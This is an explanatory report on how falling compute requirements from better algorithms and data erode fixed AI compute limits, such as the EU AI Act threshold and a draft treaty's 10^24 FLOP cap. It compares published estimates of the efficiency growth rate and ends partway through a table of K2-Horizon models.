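# How algorithmic progress weakens fixed limits on AI compute

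## How compute limits work and why better methods weaken them

A compute limit restricts how much computation a developer may use to build an artificial intelligence system, or how much computing hardware a company or state may own. The European Union and, for a time, the United States have attached legal duties to large amounts of computation, and several draft treaties would forbid amounts above a stated number. These rules target computation because systems trained with more of it tend to be more capable. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computation, so a limit that prevents developers from building a dangerous system today may allow it in a few years.

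### Training runs and the units of compute

An AI model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. In a training run, computers process large amounts of data with the model and adjust its parameters step by step to improve its outputs. The longest stage is usually pre-training, in which a language model learns general patterns from a huge amount of text. Post-training stages then adapt the model, for instance to follow instructions.

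Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps in this process. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one calculation on numbers in a format that computers use for decimals. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip or group of chips works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which has a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

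Real training runs use many chips and never reach the full rated speed, so the total is

C = S × u × T

where S is the combined speed of the chips, u the share of that speed actually achieved, and T the running time in seconds. A thousand A100s working for 100 days at half their rated speed perform about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To compare different chips, drafters often convert them into H100-equivalents, one of which is the speed of a single Nvidia H100 (989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision).

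### Why governments and treaty drafters limit compute

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to make a capable model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and sellers can withhold, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power. The supply chain is also narrow, since only one company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce advanced chips.

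Compute also has an advantage of timing. Developers plan the architecture and the amount of data in advance, so they can estimate the total FLOP before a run starts. They can test what a model is able to do only once there is a model to test. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, write that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but that nobody can confidently predict them before training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains why waiting for the test could be costly. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and the parameters of the leading openly released models fit in about a terabyte of storage. No state could be sure that a rival had deleted every copy. (Barnett is also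 one of the draft treaty's authors, so the two works are not independent.)

Outsiders can check compute without learning much else about a model. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, and can estimate a run's size without seeing the code or data. For checks between states, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors could locate the chips, verify a register of how they have been used, and confirm that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Much of the technology needed to do this with a state determined to evade the checks does not exist yet, so the proposal relies on physical access in the meantime.

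The weakest part of the case is the link between compute and danger. Under "scaling laws", a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises. Lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but neither relationship is exact. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute a very crude proxy for risk. Some specialised models are dangerous even at a tiny scale, so limits on large training runs don't restrict them. The Institute for Law & AI article gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers repurposed to look for toxic molecules. It produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

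### Reporting thresholds, run caps and holdings caps

A reporting threshold imposes duties on developers whose models exceed it, but does not ban those models. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The provider may also try to show that its model poses no such risk. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it.

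A run cap bans training any one model with more than a stated total of FLOP. The draft by Scher and colleagues would set the cap at 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

A holdings cap limits the number of chips, or the total chip speed, that a state or company may possess. A separate rule in the same draft requires any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility, but does not limit the total a state may own.

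Whether a compute limit is a trigger or a ban affects how much an inaccurate proxy matters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an objection by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who expects fixed numerical thresholds to fail because nobody knows well how much risk a given amount of compute brings, and the answer keeps shifting.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists further reasons for doubt, including that fine-tuning a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train it. Heim and Koessler answer Hooker that a threshold should serve only as a first filter, with tests of the model itself deciding which safeguards it needs. This is a good defence of reporting thresholds, but it does little to justify a run cap, because no later test corrects the number. A run cap will permit dangerous models if it is set too high or forbid harmless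 ones if it is set too low.

### Effective compute and the time to failure

Let g be the efficiency growth rate, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. If g is 3, a system that takes 9 units of compute today takes 3 units a year from now and 1 unit the year after. Effective compute restates the size of a run in terms of the methods of a chosen base year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, defines it in a 2026 newsletter as the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute. For a run of C FLOP, t years after the base year, with a steady g,

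E = C × g^t

Calculating effective compute is like adjusting prices for inflation. If methods become three times as efficient each year (g = 3), a run of 10^25 FLOP two years after the base year has an effective compute of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, because base-year methods would have needed nine times as many operations for the same result.

The same formula gives the lifetime of a fixed run cap. Suppose the cap is C, and a dangerous capability would need a larger amount, D, with the methods available when the cap takes effect. After t years the largest lawful run has an effective compute of C × g^t. Developers can lawfully build the dangerous system once this reaches D. Setting C × g^t = D, dividing by C and taking logarithms gives

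t = ln(D/C) / ln(g)

Suppose a cap of 10^25 FLOP is in place and a capability initially needs 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times more. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the cap blocks the capability for two years when g is 10 and about 4.2 years when g is 3. According to Barnett, published estimates of g range from 3 to 60.

Because the formula is logarithmic, making the cap ten times lower adds only one year if g is 10, and 2.1 years if g is 3, however strict the cap was before. If the true value of D is a tenth of the estimate, the delay is shorter by the same amount, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities.

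A limit protects only as far as the best system developers can build within it falls short of the capability the drafters want to prevent. Measured in compute, this margin is D / (C × g^t). In the example with g = 10, the margin is 100 at the start and 10 after one year. After two years it is 1, which means no margin is left.

The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions. It treats progress as steady, but progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. At g = 3, one such invention would immediately shorten the time a cap stays effective by 1.8 years. The formula also assumes that a new method saves the same share of compute in small and large runs, which is not always true. Finally, it assumes that the level of capability considered dangerous stays fixed,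 although better defences could make a given capability less dangerous over time.

Drafters could in principle define the limit in effective compute, so that it tightened automatically. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against this for now. Researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to use, the figure is reliable only after training, and checking it may require access to a developer's trade secrets. Raw FLOP is attractive because it avoids these problems.

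### What drives the decline, and which limits it affects

Better training methods and better data reduce the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model. People often call this "algorithmic progress", but the Epoch AI newsletter suggests that most of it may come from data, including text that stronger models generate. Distillation, for example, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and used about 3% as much training compute. Better methods and data weaken every kind of compute limit, because developers can train a more capable model under a run cap and can train an equally capable one sooner with the chips that a holdings cap permits.

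Faster or cheaper chips are a separate matter. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate the two with a simple model. Money i buys an amount of compute b = f_h(i), where f_h stands for the state of hardware. That compute yields performance p = f_a(b), where f_a stands for the state of algorithms. Together,

p = f_a(f_h(i))

A run cap fixes b, so better hardware makes the largest permitted run cheaper but no more capable. Only improvements in f_a raise the performance available under the cap. Faster chips also don't weaken a holdings cap written in total FLOP/s, because fewer of them fill the quota. But they do weaken a cap on the number of chips, because each new generation raises the total speed that the owner may legally have.

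Hardware also improves, but more slowly than methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at about 1.3 times a year. This growth still matters for enforcing a run cap because it makes secret violations cheaper. With g = 3, the cost of training a given forbidden system falls by a factor of about 3.9 a year (3 × 1.3). For a reporting threshold, the effect is mainly administrative, because more companies can afford a run above the threshold and regulators have to supervise more of them.

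Developers can also improve a model after pre-training, by fine-tuning it, giving it tools or letting it work longer on each question. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these enhancements can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute. How far they weaken a cap on training runs depends on which compute the cap counts. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, since developers fine-tune the same model many times. The EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and the draft by Scher and colleagues includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run.

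No definition of training covers inference, the computation a finished model does to answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from training efficiency, because inference techniques can raise capability with no extra training compute. A holdings cap has an advantage here because inference also uses chips, so the cap limits how much of it an owner can do at once.

### Absolute and practical failure

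According to Barnett, a training limit works only if models trained below it are not dangerous and advanced models still require large, monitored clusters. The limit fails absolutely once a dangerous model can lawfully be trained below it, and the time-to-failure formula calculates how long that takes. Lowering the limit restores the safety margin, provided that the authorities do so before anyone trains such a model.

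A limit fails in practice when the second condition no longer holds, because the dangerous run, though still illegal, has become too small for inspectors to find. At g = 3, a three-month run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 of the same chips in two years and about 120 in four. Scher and colleagues warn that, if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the threshold at which a given policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point", and expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other controls do.

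Lowering a cap does not help with practical failure and can make it happen sooner. Each reduction makes smaller runs illegal, so inspectors must look for smaller groups of chips, in more places and among more potential violators.

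## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

Compute limits fail sooner when g is larger, and researchers disagree widely about its size. Epoch AI collected the published estimates for pre-training and found that they range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, including error bars. Small datasets explain part of this spread, but researchers also measure different things and call them all "algorithmic progress". Drafters who take g from the wrong kind of study could be wrong by years about how long a limit will last.

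To estimate g from existing models, a researcher needs each model's training compute, capability and release date. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish how much compute they used for training. Capability is also hard to track over long periods, because models soon score close to the maximum on any given benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks).

### Prediction error from 2012 to 2023

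The usual figure of "3 times a year" comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They compared 231 language models by how well the models predicted text, rather than by benchmark scores. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

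The researchers then fitted formulas in which loss depends on the scale of training and on the date. If a newer model has a lower loss than an older one of the same scale, the formula attributes the difference to better methods. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which makes g about 2.8 (range 1.8 to 5.3). They estimated that the transformer alone contributed the equivalent of almost two years of this progress, and that Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data, contributed another 8 to 16 months.

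The main weakness is that developers adopted better methods in the same years they bought much more compute. A formula can therefore attribute the same gain to either cause, and the dozens of formulas the researchers tried gave a wide range of answers. Their approach also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. In its 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI concedes that this is false and reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would halve about every six years.

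The study gives a historical estimate for only one stage of training, pre-training. Its data end in 2023, before developers began to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### A common scale for benchmarks

Benchmark scores are closer than loss to the abilities that drafters worry about, and they include the effects of post-training. To compare models across years, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that

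score = σ(s × (a − d))

where a is the model's ability, d the benchmark's difficulty, s how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Many models have results on several benchmarks, so the fit links an old model to a new one even if nobody tested both on the same questions. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65.

The next step relates ability to training compute, C:

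a = k × ln(C) + q

Here k is the gain in ability from more compute, and q stands for the quality of the methods and data. If q rises by Δq in a year, developers can reach the same ability with ln(C) lower by Δq/k, so

g = exp(Δq / k)

The researchers estimated k from families of models that differ in size but share the same methods and data. They had enough results for only three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, and q rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. These values give g = exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

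Because k appears in an exponent, a modest error in k changes g a lot. Llama 2's k of 0.20 gives a g of about 4. Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives about 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why this family differs. Their full range for g is 1 to 50. When they estimated k from all models at once, g fell to 2.7, but they consider this estimate biased downwards because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes too much of the improvement to compute. Restricting the trend to the models with the best methods for their compute, whether or not they were the most capable overall, raised the central estimate to 9.

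The same fit suggests that ability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year if a cap held the compute for each training run constant. At that rate, developers would need about three and a half years to cross the 1.05-unit gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. With the researchers' range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, it would take about two to ten years.

This calculation assumes that better methods save the same share of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test that.

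### Matching an existing model with less compute

A more direct method is to measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly other models reach an existing level of capability with less compute. Frontier progress is the efficiency gain at the largest scale of training, where new capabilities first appear. It is harder to observe because measuring it properly would require training a very large model with outdated methods and comparing it with a modern one.

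Catch-up can be the faster of the two because developers can distil an existing strong model into smaller ones. Competitors also know that the result is possible and may learn how it was done.

An estimate of catch-up progress of about 60 times a year, which is also the top of the range that Barnett cites, rests on models released between 2023 and 2025. It combines public estimates of their training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The calculation has four steps:

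1. Choose a score on the index, such as 30.
2. Go through the models that reached this score in order of release, and keep each one that used less compute than all before it.
3. Plot the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fit a straight line. At a score of 30, the line falls by 1.22 powers of ten a year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of about 17.
4. Repeat this for scores from 5 to 60, in steps of five, and average the slopes.

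The average gives more weight to the scores with better data and excludes those of 50 and above, where the lines are fitted to less than two months of releases. By this average, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of 57 a year (1.76 powers of ten), halving every two months. The unweighted median across all the scores is a factor of 16 a year (1.21 powers of ten), or a halving every three months.

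The mean is so much higher because of the line for a score of 45. Its slope is 4.5 orders of magnitude a year, which would mean a 30,000-fold fall in the compute needed in a year. Seven of the nine slopes in the mean lie between 0.9 and 1.9. Without the score of 45, the weighted mean would fall from 57 to about 25.

The first model on the steep line is Grok 3, which xAI trained with an exceptional amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less. Training methods did not improve much in that week, so the line is steep partly because Grok 3 was an inefficient starting point. But it stays steep without Grok 3. Removing both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another very large model, from the data lowers the mean to 44 and leaves the median at 16.

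The lines also cover short periods. The line for a score of 30 is based on five models released within nine months, so its annual rate is partly an extrapolation.

A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gives some independent support. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold in a year. But the newer model writes much longer answers and costs more to run. Some of the compute saved in training is therefore used at inference, which a run cap does not count.

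Several other features of the data probably make catch-up look faster than it is. Developers tune new models to popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. The index also includes tasks, such as using software tools, that few people trained models to do two years earlier.

Missing compute figures can bias the estimated rate of decline in either direction. OpenAI's o1, whose compute figure is missing, was probably the first model at Grok 3's level. If it used less compute than Grok 3, the trend line starts too high and falls too steeply. If the most efficient recent model is missing instead, the line ends too high, which makes the estimated decline too slow.

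The researcher who calculated the range of 16 to 60 treats it as the output of one method and puts the actual rate at about 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A critic who had called the method unreliable made a forecast for the following year that implied a factor of about 13, so both put catch-up well above 3 times a year. Ho and colleagues had done a similar calculation with their own scale to check their main result, and got a median of about 10, with individual values from 2 to 400.

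### Epoch AI's 2026 reassessment

In the 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI's best guess is that the total training compute needed for a given capability, including post-training, falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The estimate is a judgement based on the literature as a whole, and Epoch AI warns that it could change from one day to the next.

One of the newsletter's checks compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but the newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Combining this gap with the rate at which MMLU scores rise with compute gives an estimate for g of 2 to 5.

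That range is below the best guess, and the newsletter itself gives a reason to doubt a figure as high as 10. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10 times a year would imply that methods became about a million times more efficient between them. The two models' designs do not look different enough to account for this. Data quality and scale-dependent innovations, which save a larger share of compute in larger runs, may each explain much of the gap.

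No estimate fully captures post-training. Developers have published too little about their post-training compute for anyone to calculate a reliable trend. The three Epoch AI estimates are also not independent, since Ho led both studies and wrote the newsletter.

### The cost of running a model

A second figure of about 3 times a year concerns inference, so it supports the 2024 estimate less directly than it might seem. It comes from *The Price of Progress*, in which Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls. They recovered price lists for April 2024 to October 2025 from the Internet Archive and multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. They estimated the price trend for models with equal scores, keeping only those that no earlier model had beaten on both price and performance.

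For these models, prices fell 5 to 10 times a year on a set of difficult science questions and on a mathematics test. Prices can fall because of competition or cheaper chips as well as better methods. To remove the effect of competition, the study looked separately at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because their sellers have little room for markup. It then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a decline of about 3 times a year.

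This is a careful way to separate the causes, but the rates behind the average vary widely. Across all models on the science questions, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7 in the lowest. For software engineering, Gundlach and colleagues had so few models that the data are consistent with no progress.

A threefold fall in inference compute does not imply the same fall in training compute. The paper relies on a rule of thumb that a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute, while the compute it uses per token grows in proportion to its size. If the rule held exactly and answers stayed the same length, a model that needed a third of the compute to run would need a ninth of the compute to train. In practice, developers often train small models on far more data than the rule suggests, to reduce the compute needed to run them, so the fall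 in training compute can't be reliably calculated from the fall in inference compute. The inference figure is useful for estimating how much work someone can get from a fixed number of chips, but it is not evidence that g is 3.

### Better algorithms or better data

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that improvements to the learning algorithm itself have been much smaller than usually estimated. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, accepts that the transformer and the Chinchilla correction made a large difference. He estimates that all other such improvements since 2018 have raised compute efficiency by a factor of at most about 10, or roughly 30% a year. He attributes a factor of 2 or 3 to "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token, and a factor of less than 1.5 to five other well-known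 changes combined. He allows another factor of 2 for techniques that nobody has measured well.

He puts other kinds of progress in separate categories, including techniques for handling longer texts, engineering that makes better use of the chips, better data, and post-training methods that he does not think an efficiency figure can describe. He thinks the 2024 estimate of an 8-month halving time is largely an artefact of scale-dependent innovations, because developers got more out of the transformer simply by training larger models.

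Byrnes is also sceptical of a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency improves about fourfold each year. At that rate, efficiency would rise by a factor of about 16,000 in seven years. Even when Byrnes reads Amodei more cautiously, he gets a factor of at least 3,000, which he finds hard to believe. He suspects double counting. When a company adds chips, the chips often spend more time waiting for data from one another, and engineers then work to restore the lost speed. Counting both the added chips and the restored speed as progress counts the same gain twice.

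This kind of engineering raises u in the formula for training compute, C = S × u × T, where u is the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve. An owner can then perform more FLOP with the same chips, which matters under a holdings cap, but a capability still needs the same number of FLOP. A commenter on Byrnes's post showed that the effect has been small, with reported values of u between 38% and 55% for large runs from 2022 to 2025, compared with 30% for a single chip in 2019.

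As a check on his breakdown, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small program that trains a model with the abilities of GPT-2 for about $73. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, so the cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the chips 2.5 and better data 8. Only the algorithms and data reduce the FLOP needed, by a combined factor of 40, which gives a g of about 1.7 over seven years. This is a rough breakdown of one example, at a scale far below anything a treaty would limit, but it suggests that g may have been below 3 for some capabilities.

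Other commenters thought Byrnes's categories were too narrow. One argued that post-training does save compute, because it can make a small model match a much larger one that hasn't had it. Another listed 15 techniques in recent Chinese models that the experiments behind Byrnes's figures had not covered, including a training method called Muon that may halve the compute needed by itself. A co-author replied that the experiments were meant only to explain progress up to 2023. After the first round of comments, Byrnes raised his estimate for learning algorithms from a factor of 3–5 to about 10.

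The discussion also showed how hard it is to separate the effects of algorithms from those of data. Google DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher needed about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a test of everyday reasoning. A commenter offered this as evidence of better methods without distillation, but Byrnes pointed out that DeepMind had also trained Gopher on 20 times as much text from books.

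The distinction between better algorithms and better data matters little for a run cap at first, because both weaken the cap. Byrnes's argument therefore lowers the estimate of pure algorithmic progress much more than it lowers g. The distinction matters more for forecasts. Engineers can repeat distillation with each new generation of stronger models, but only if developers keep building them. If an agreement stopped that development, catch-up progress could lose one of its main sources.

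### OpenAI's loss record and the acceleration of 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of models it had trained since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as a common measure of progress for AI companies and as a basis for shared safety standards. Pachocki argues that most of the intelligence of modern systems comes from training them to predict very large amounts of data, so progress in prediction is the trend to watch.

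Two days later, the evaluation group METR published an analysis of the record, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

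This does not mean that g became seven times larger. Loss depends on effective compute, E, which also grows when developers use more FLOP. Suppose the training compute of OpenAI's models grows by a factor of c each year. Effective compute then grows by c × g. In a standard scaling law, loss L approaches a floor L₀ as effective compute rises:

L = L₀ + A × E^(−α)

where A and α are constants. The yearly fall in loss is then

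α × (L − L₀) × ln(c × g)

The distance to the floor, L − L₀, shrinks over time, so steady growth in effective compute should reduce loss more and more slowly. For loss to fall seven times faster, ln(c × g) has to be at least seven times larger. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year before 2026, it would have had to grow 10^7-fold a year afterwards, which is not credible. If it had only been doubling each year, it would have had to grow 2^7-fold, or 128-fold, which is remarkable but conceivable for a short period. The most natural reading is that OpenAI's pre-training had improved unusually slowly before 2026, or that something outside the formula changed, such as the share of code in the training data increasing.

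Even if the growth was 128-fold, we could not tell from the losses alone how much came from more compute and how much from better methods. OpenAI might have used 32 times the compute with methods 4 times as efficient, or 8 times the compute with methods 16 times as efficient.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that needs no lasting change in g. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving together. On this account the company solved its problems, applied the accumulated improvements and then made several larger runs in quick succession with compute that it already had. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks it should be the default explanation.

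The individual losses fit this account fairly well. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. That drop of 0.08 is about as large as the whole decline along METR's fitted line between 2022 and February 2026, so the slow period looks more like one early drop followed by a long plateau than a steady decline.

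Even with a constant g of 3, a ninefold gain would have appeared in one model if OpenAI had held back two years of improvements. Such a delay would still matter for a limit, because regulators who infer g from released models could see little progress for two years and then lose much of their margin at once.

Better methods probably account for part of the acceleration, though nobody outside the company can say how much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR's staff who thinks gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the recent speed-up in AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki also expects a burst of new pre-training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI systems contributing to the discoveries. In that case g would rise, and every historical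 estimate would be too low. To separate efficiency from scale, researchers would need each model's training compute as well as its loss.

Loss also omits much of the progress that benchmarks capture. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to Pachocki with his own company's loss curve. He notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves through rewards for good answers. For example, Lorica reports roughly equal losses for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

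In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the capability gains that loss doesn't capture across open-weight reasoning models in November 2026. Among models with equal loss, capability still rose about half as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar for loss on code and loss on web text. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to closed models. If it does, estimates of g from loss, including the 8-month halving time, leave out a large part of what weakens a compute limit.

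### Low, middle and high values of g

The appropriate value depends on what the limit is meant to prevent. If a developer has already built a system with the dangerous capability, others can learn from it, so drafters need catch-up estimates. If nobody has reached the capability, they need the rate of frontier progress. The evidence for that rate is weaker and its central estimates are mostly lower, so a value of 60 would probably overstate how quickly the limit fails.

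The three values in the table cover most of this range, but the studies' error bars extend beyond both ends of it. The halving time in months is 12 × ln(2) / ln(g).

| g | Halving time | Time for a tenfold fall | What the value measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (low) | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | How fast the pre-training compute needed for a given prediction error fell between 2012 and 2023 |
| 10 (middle) | 3.6 months | 1 year | How fast the total training compute for a given capability is falling now, including the effects of data and post-training, as a best guess |
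| 60 (high) | 2.0 months | 6.7 months | How fast developers matched the benchmark scores of existing models with less training compute between 2023 and 2025, with stronger models available to learn from |

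## A fixed limit on training runs: the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in a draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, released a draft treaty to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the treaty. The draft gives exact numbers for a cap on training runs and published reasons for them, so we can use it to see what the growth rates above would mean for a real proposal.

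### What the draft forbids

Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run above 10^24 FLOP. They would cap post-training at 10^23 FLOP, and they count any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training.

Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, while smaller runs would not. The developer would first give the coalition's technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP required. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing, and the run could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also authorise runs above the ceiling for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

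At their full rated speed, 16 H100s perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in two years. A run at the ceiling would cost about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

Anyone could keep using models trained before the agreement, whatever their size. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. They had openly released many of these, so no government could recall them.

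### Counting FLOP in different number formats

Chips can calculate faster with shorter numbers, which are less precise. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If a treaty counted all operations in 16-bit equivalents, a developer who switched to 8-bit numbers could perform twice as many operations under the same cap.

The draft closes this gap by counting each run both in 16-bit equivalents and in operations in the format actually used, then applying the higher figure. The draft doesn't specify the conversion, but its measure of chip speed multiplies operations by the length of the numbers in bits. On that basis, 10^24 operations with 8-bit numbers equal 5 × 10^23 operations at 16 bits, and the run counts as 10^24 because the actual number is higher. The same number of 32-bit operations counts as 2 × 10^24 and exceeds the ceiling.

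Short formats therefore save time and money but do not increase the number of operations the cap allows. This matters more as developers move to shorter formats. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), for example, reports that Thinking Machines trained most of the parameters of a small model in a 4-bit format.

### Why the ceiling is below existing models

The ceiling is about a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and a fifth of that used for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). MIRI does not consider either model dangerous in the relevant sense. It set the ceiling lower mainly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but researchers cannot reliably predict from loss whether a model will have an ability such as automating AI research. The laws also assume that methods and data stay the same,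 but both are currently changing.

MIRI also thought that the leading models of 2025 might already be close to having some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It hopes that the unacceptable level of capability is above that of today's best models, but sets the limit below them as a precaution.

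The other reason for the low ceiling is that MIRI expected one or two years to pass before an agreement took effect, and better algorithms would make new models trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable in the meantime. Scher and colleagues therefore describe the low ceiling as a buffer against algorithmic progress.

The buffer is small, however. A four- to fivefold gap lasts 1.3 to 1.5 years at g = 3, seven or eight months at g = 10, and four or five months at g = 60. After that, developers can train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B under the ceiling. At g = 10, the buffer would be gone by the time the agreement took effect.

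MIRI acknowledges that it is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins. One commenter on MIRI's essay thought that 10^20 FLOP might be enough, an amount that one H100 can perform in little more than a day. If so, the ceiling would not prevent someone from training a superintelligence even at the start of the agreement.

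### What developers can train at the ceiling in late 2026

Few developers publish enough to show what a run of this size now produces. An exception is the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), it describes six models and releases their data, code and training records. A common rule of thumb gives their training compute:

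C ≈ 6 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and T is here the number of training tokens. The 7B model uses 6.9 billion parameters per token and trained on about 24 trillion tokens, so its compute was about 10^24 FLOP. This leaves out reinforcement learning and the extra cost of long inputs, so the model is close to the ceiling rather than clearly below it.

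The table applies the rule to four of the models. Terminal-Bench tests how well models complete computer tasks using typed commands, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions on a broad range of subjects.

| K2-Horizon model | Training compute (FLOP) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
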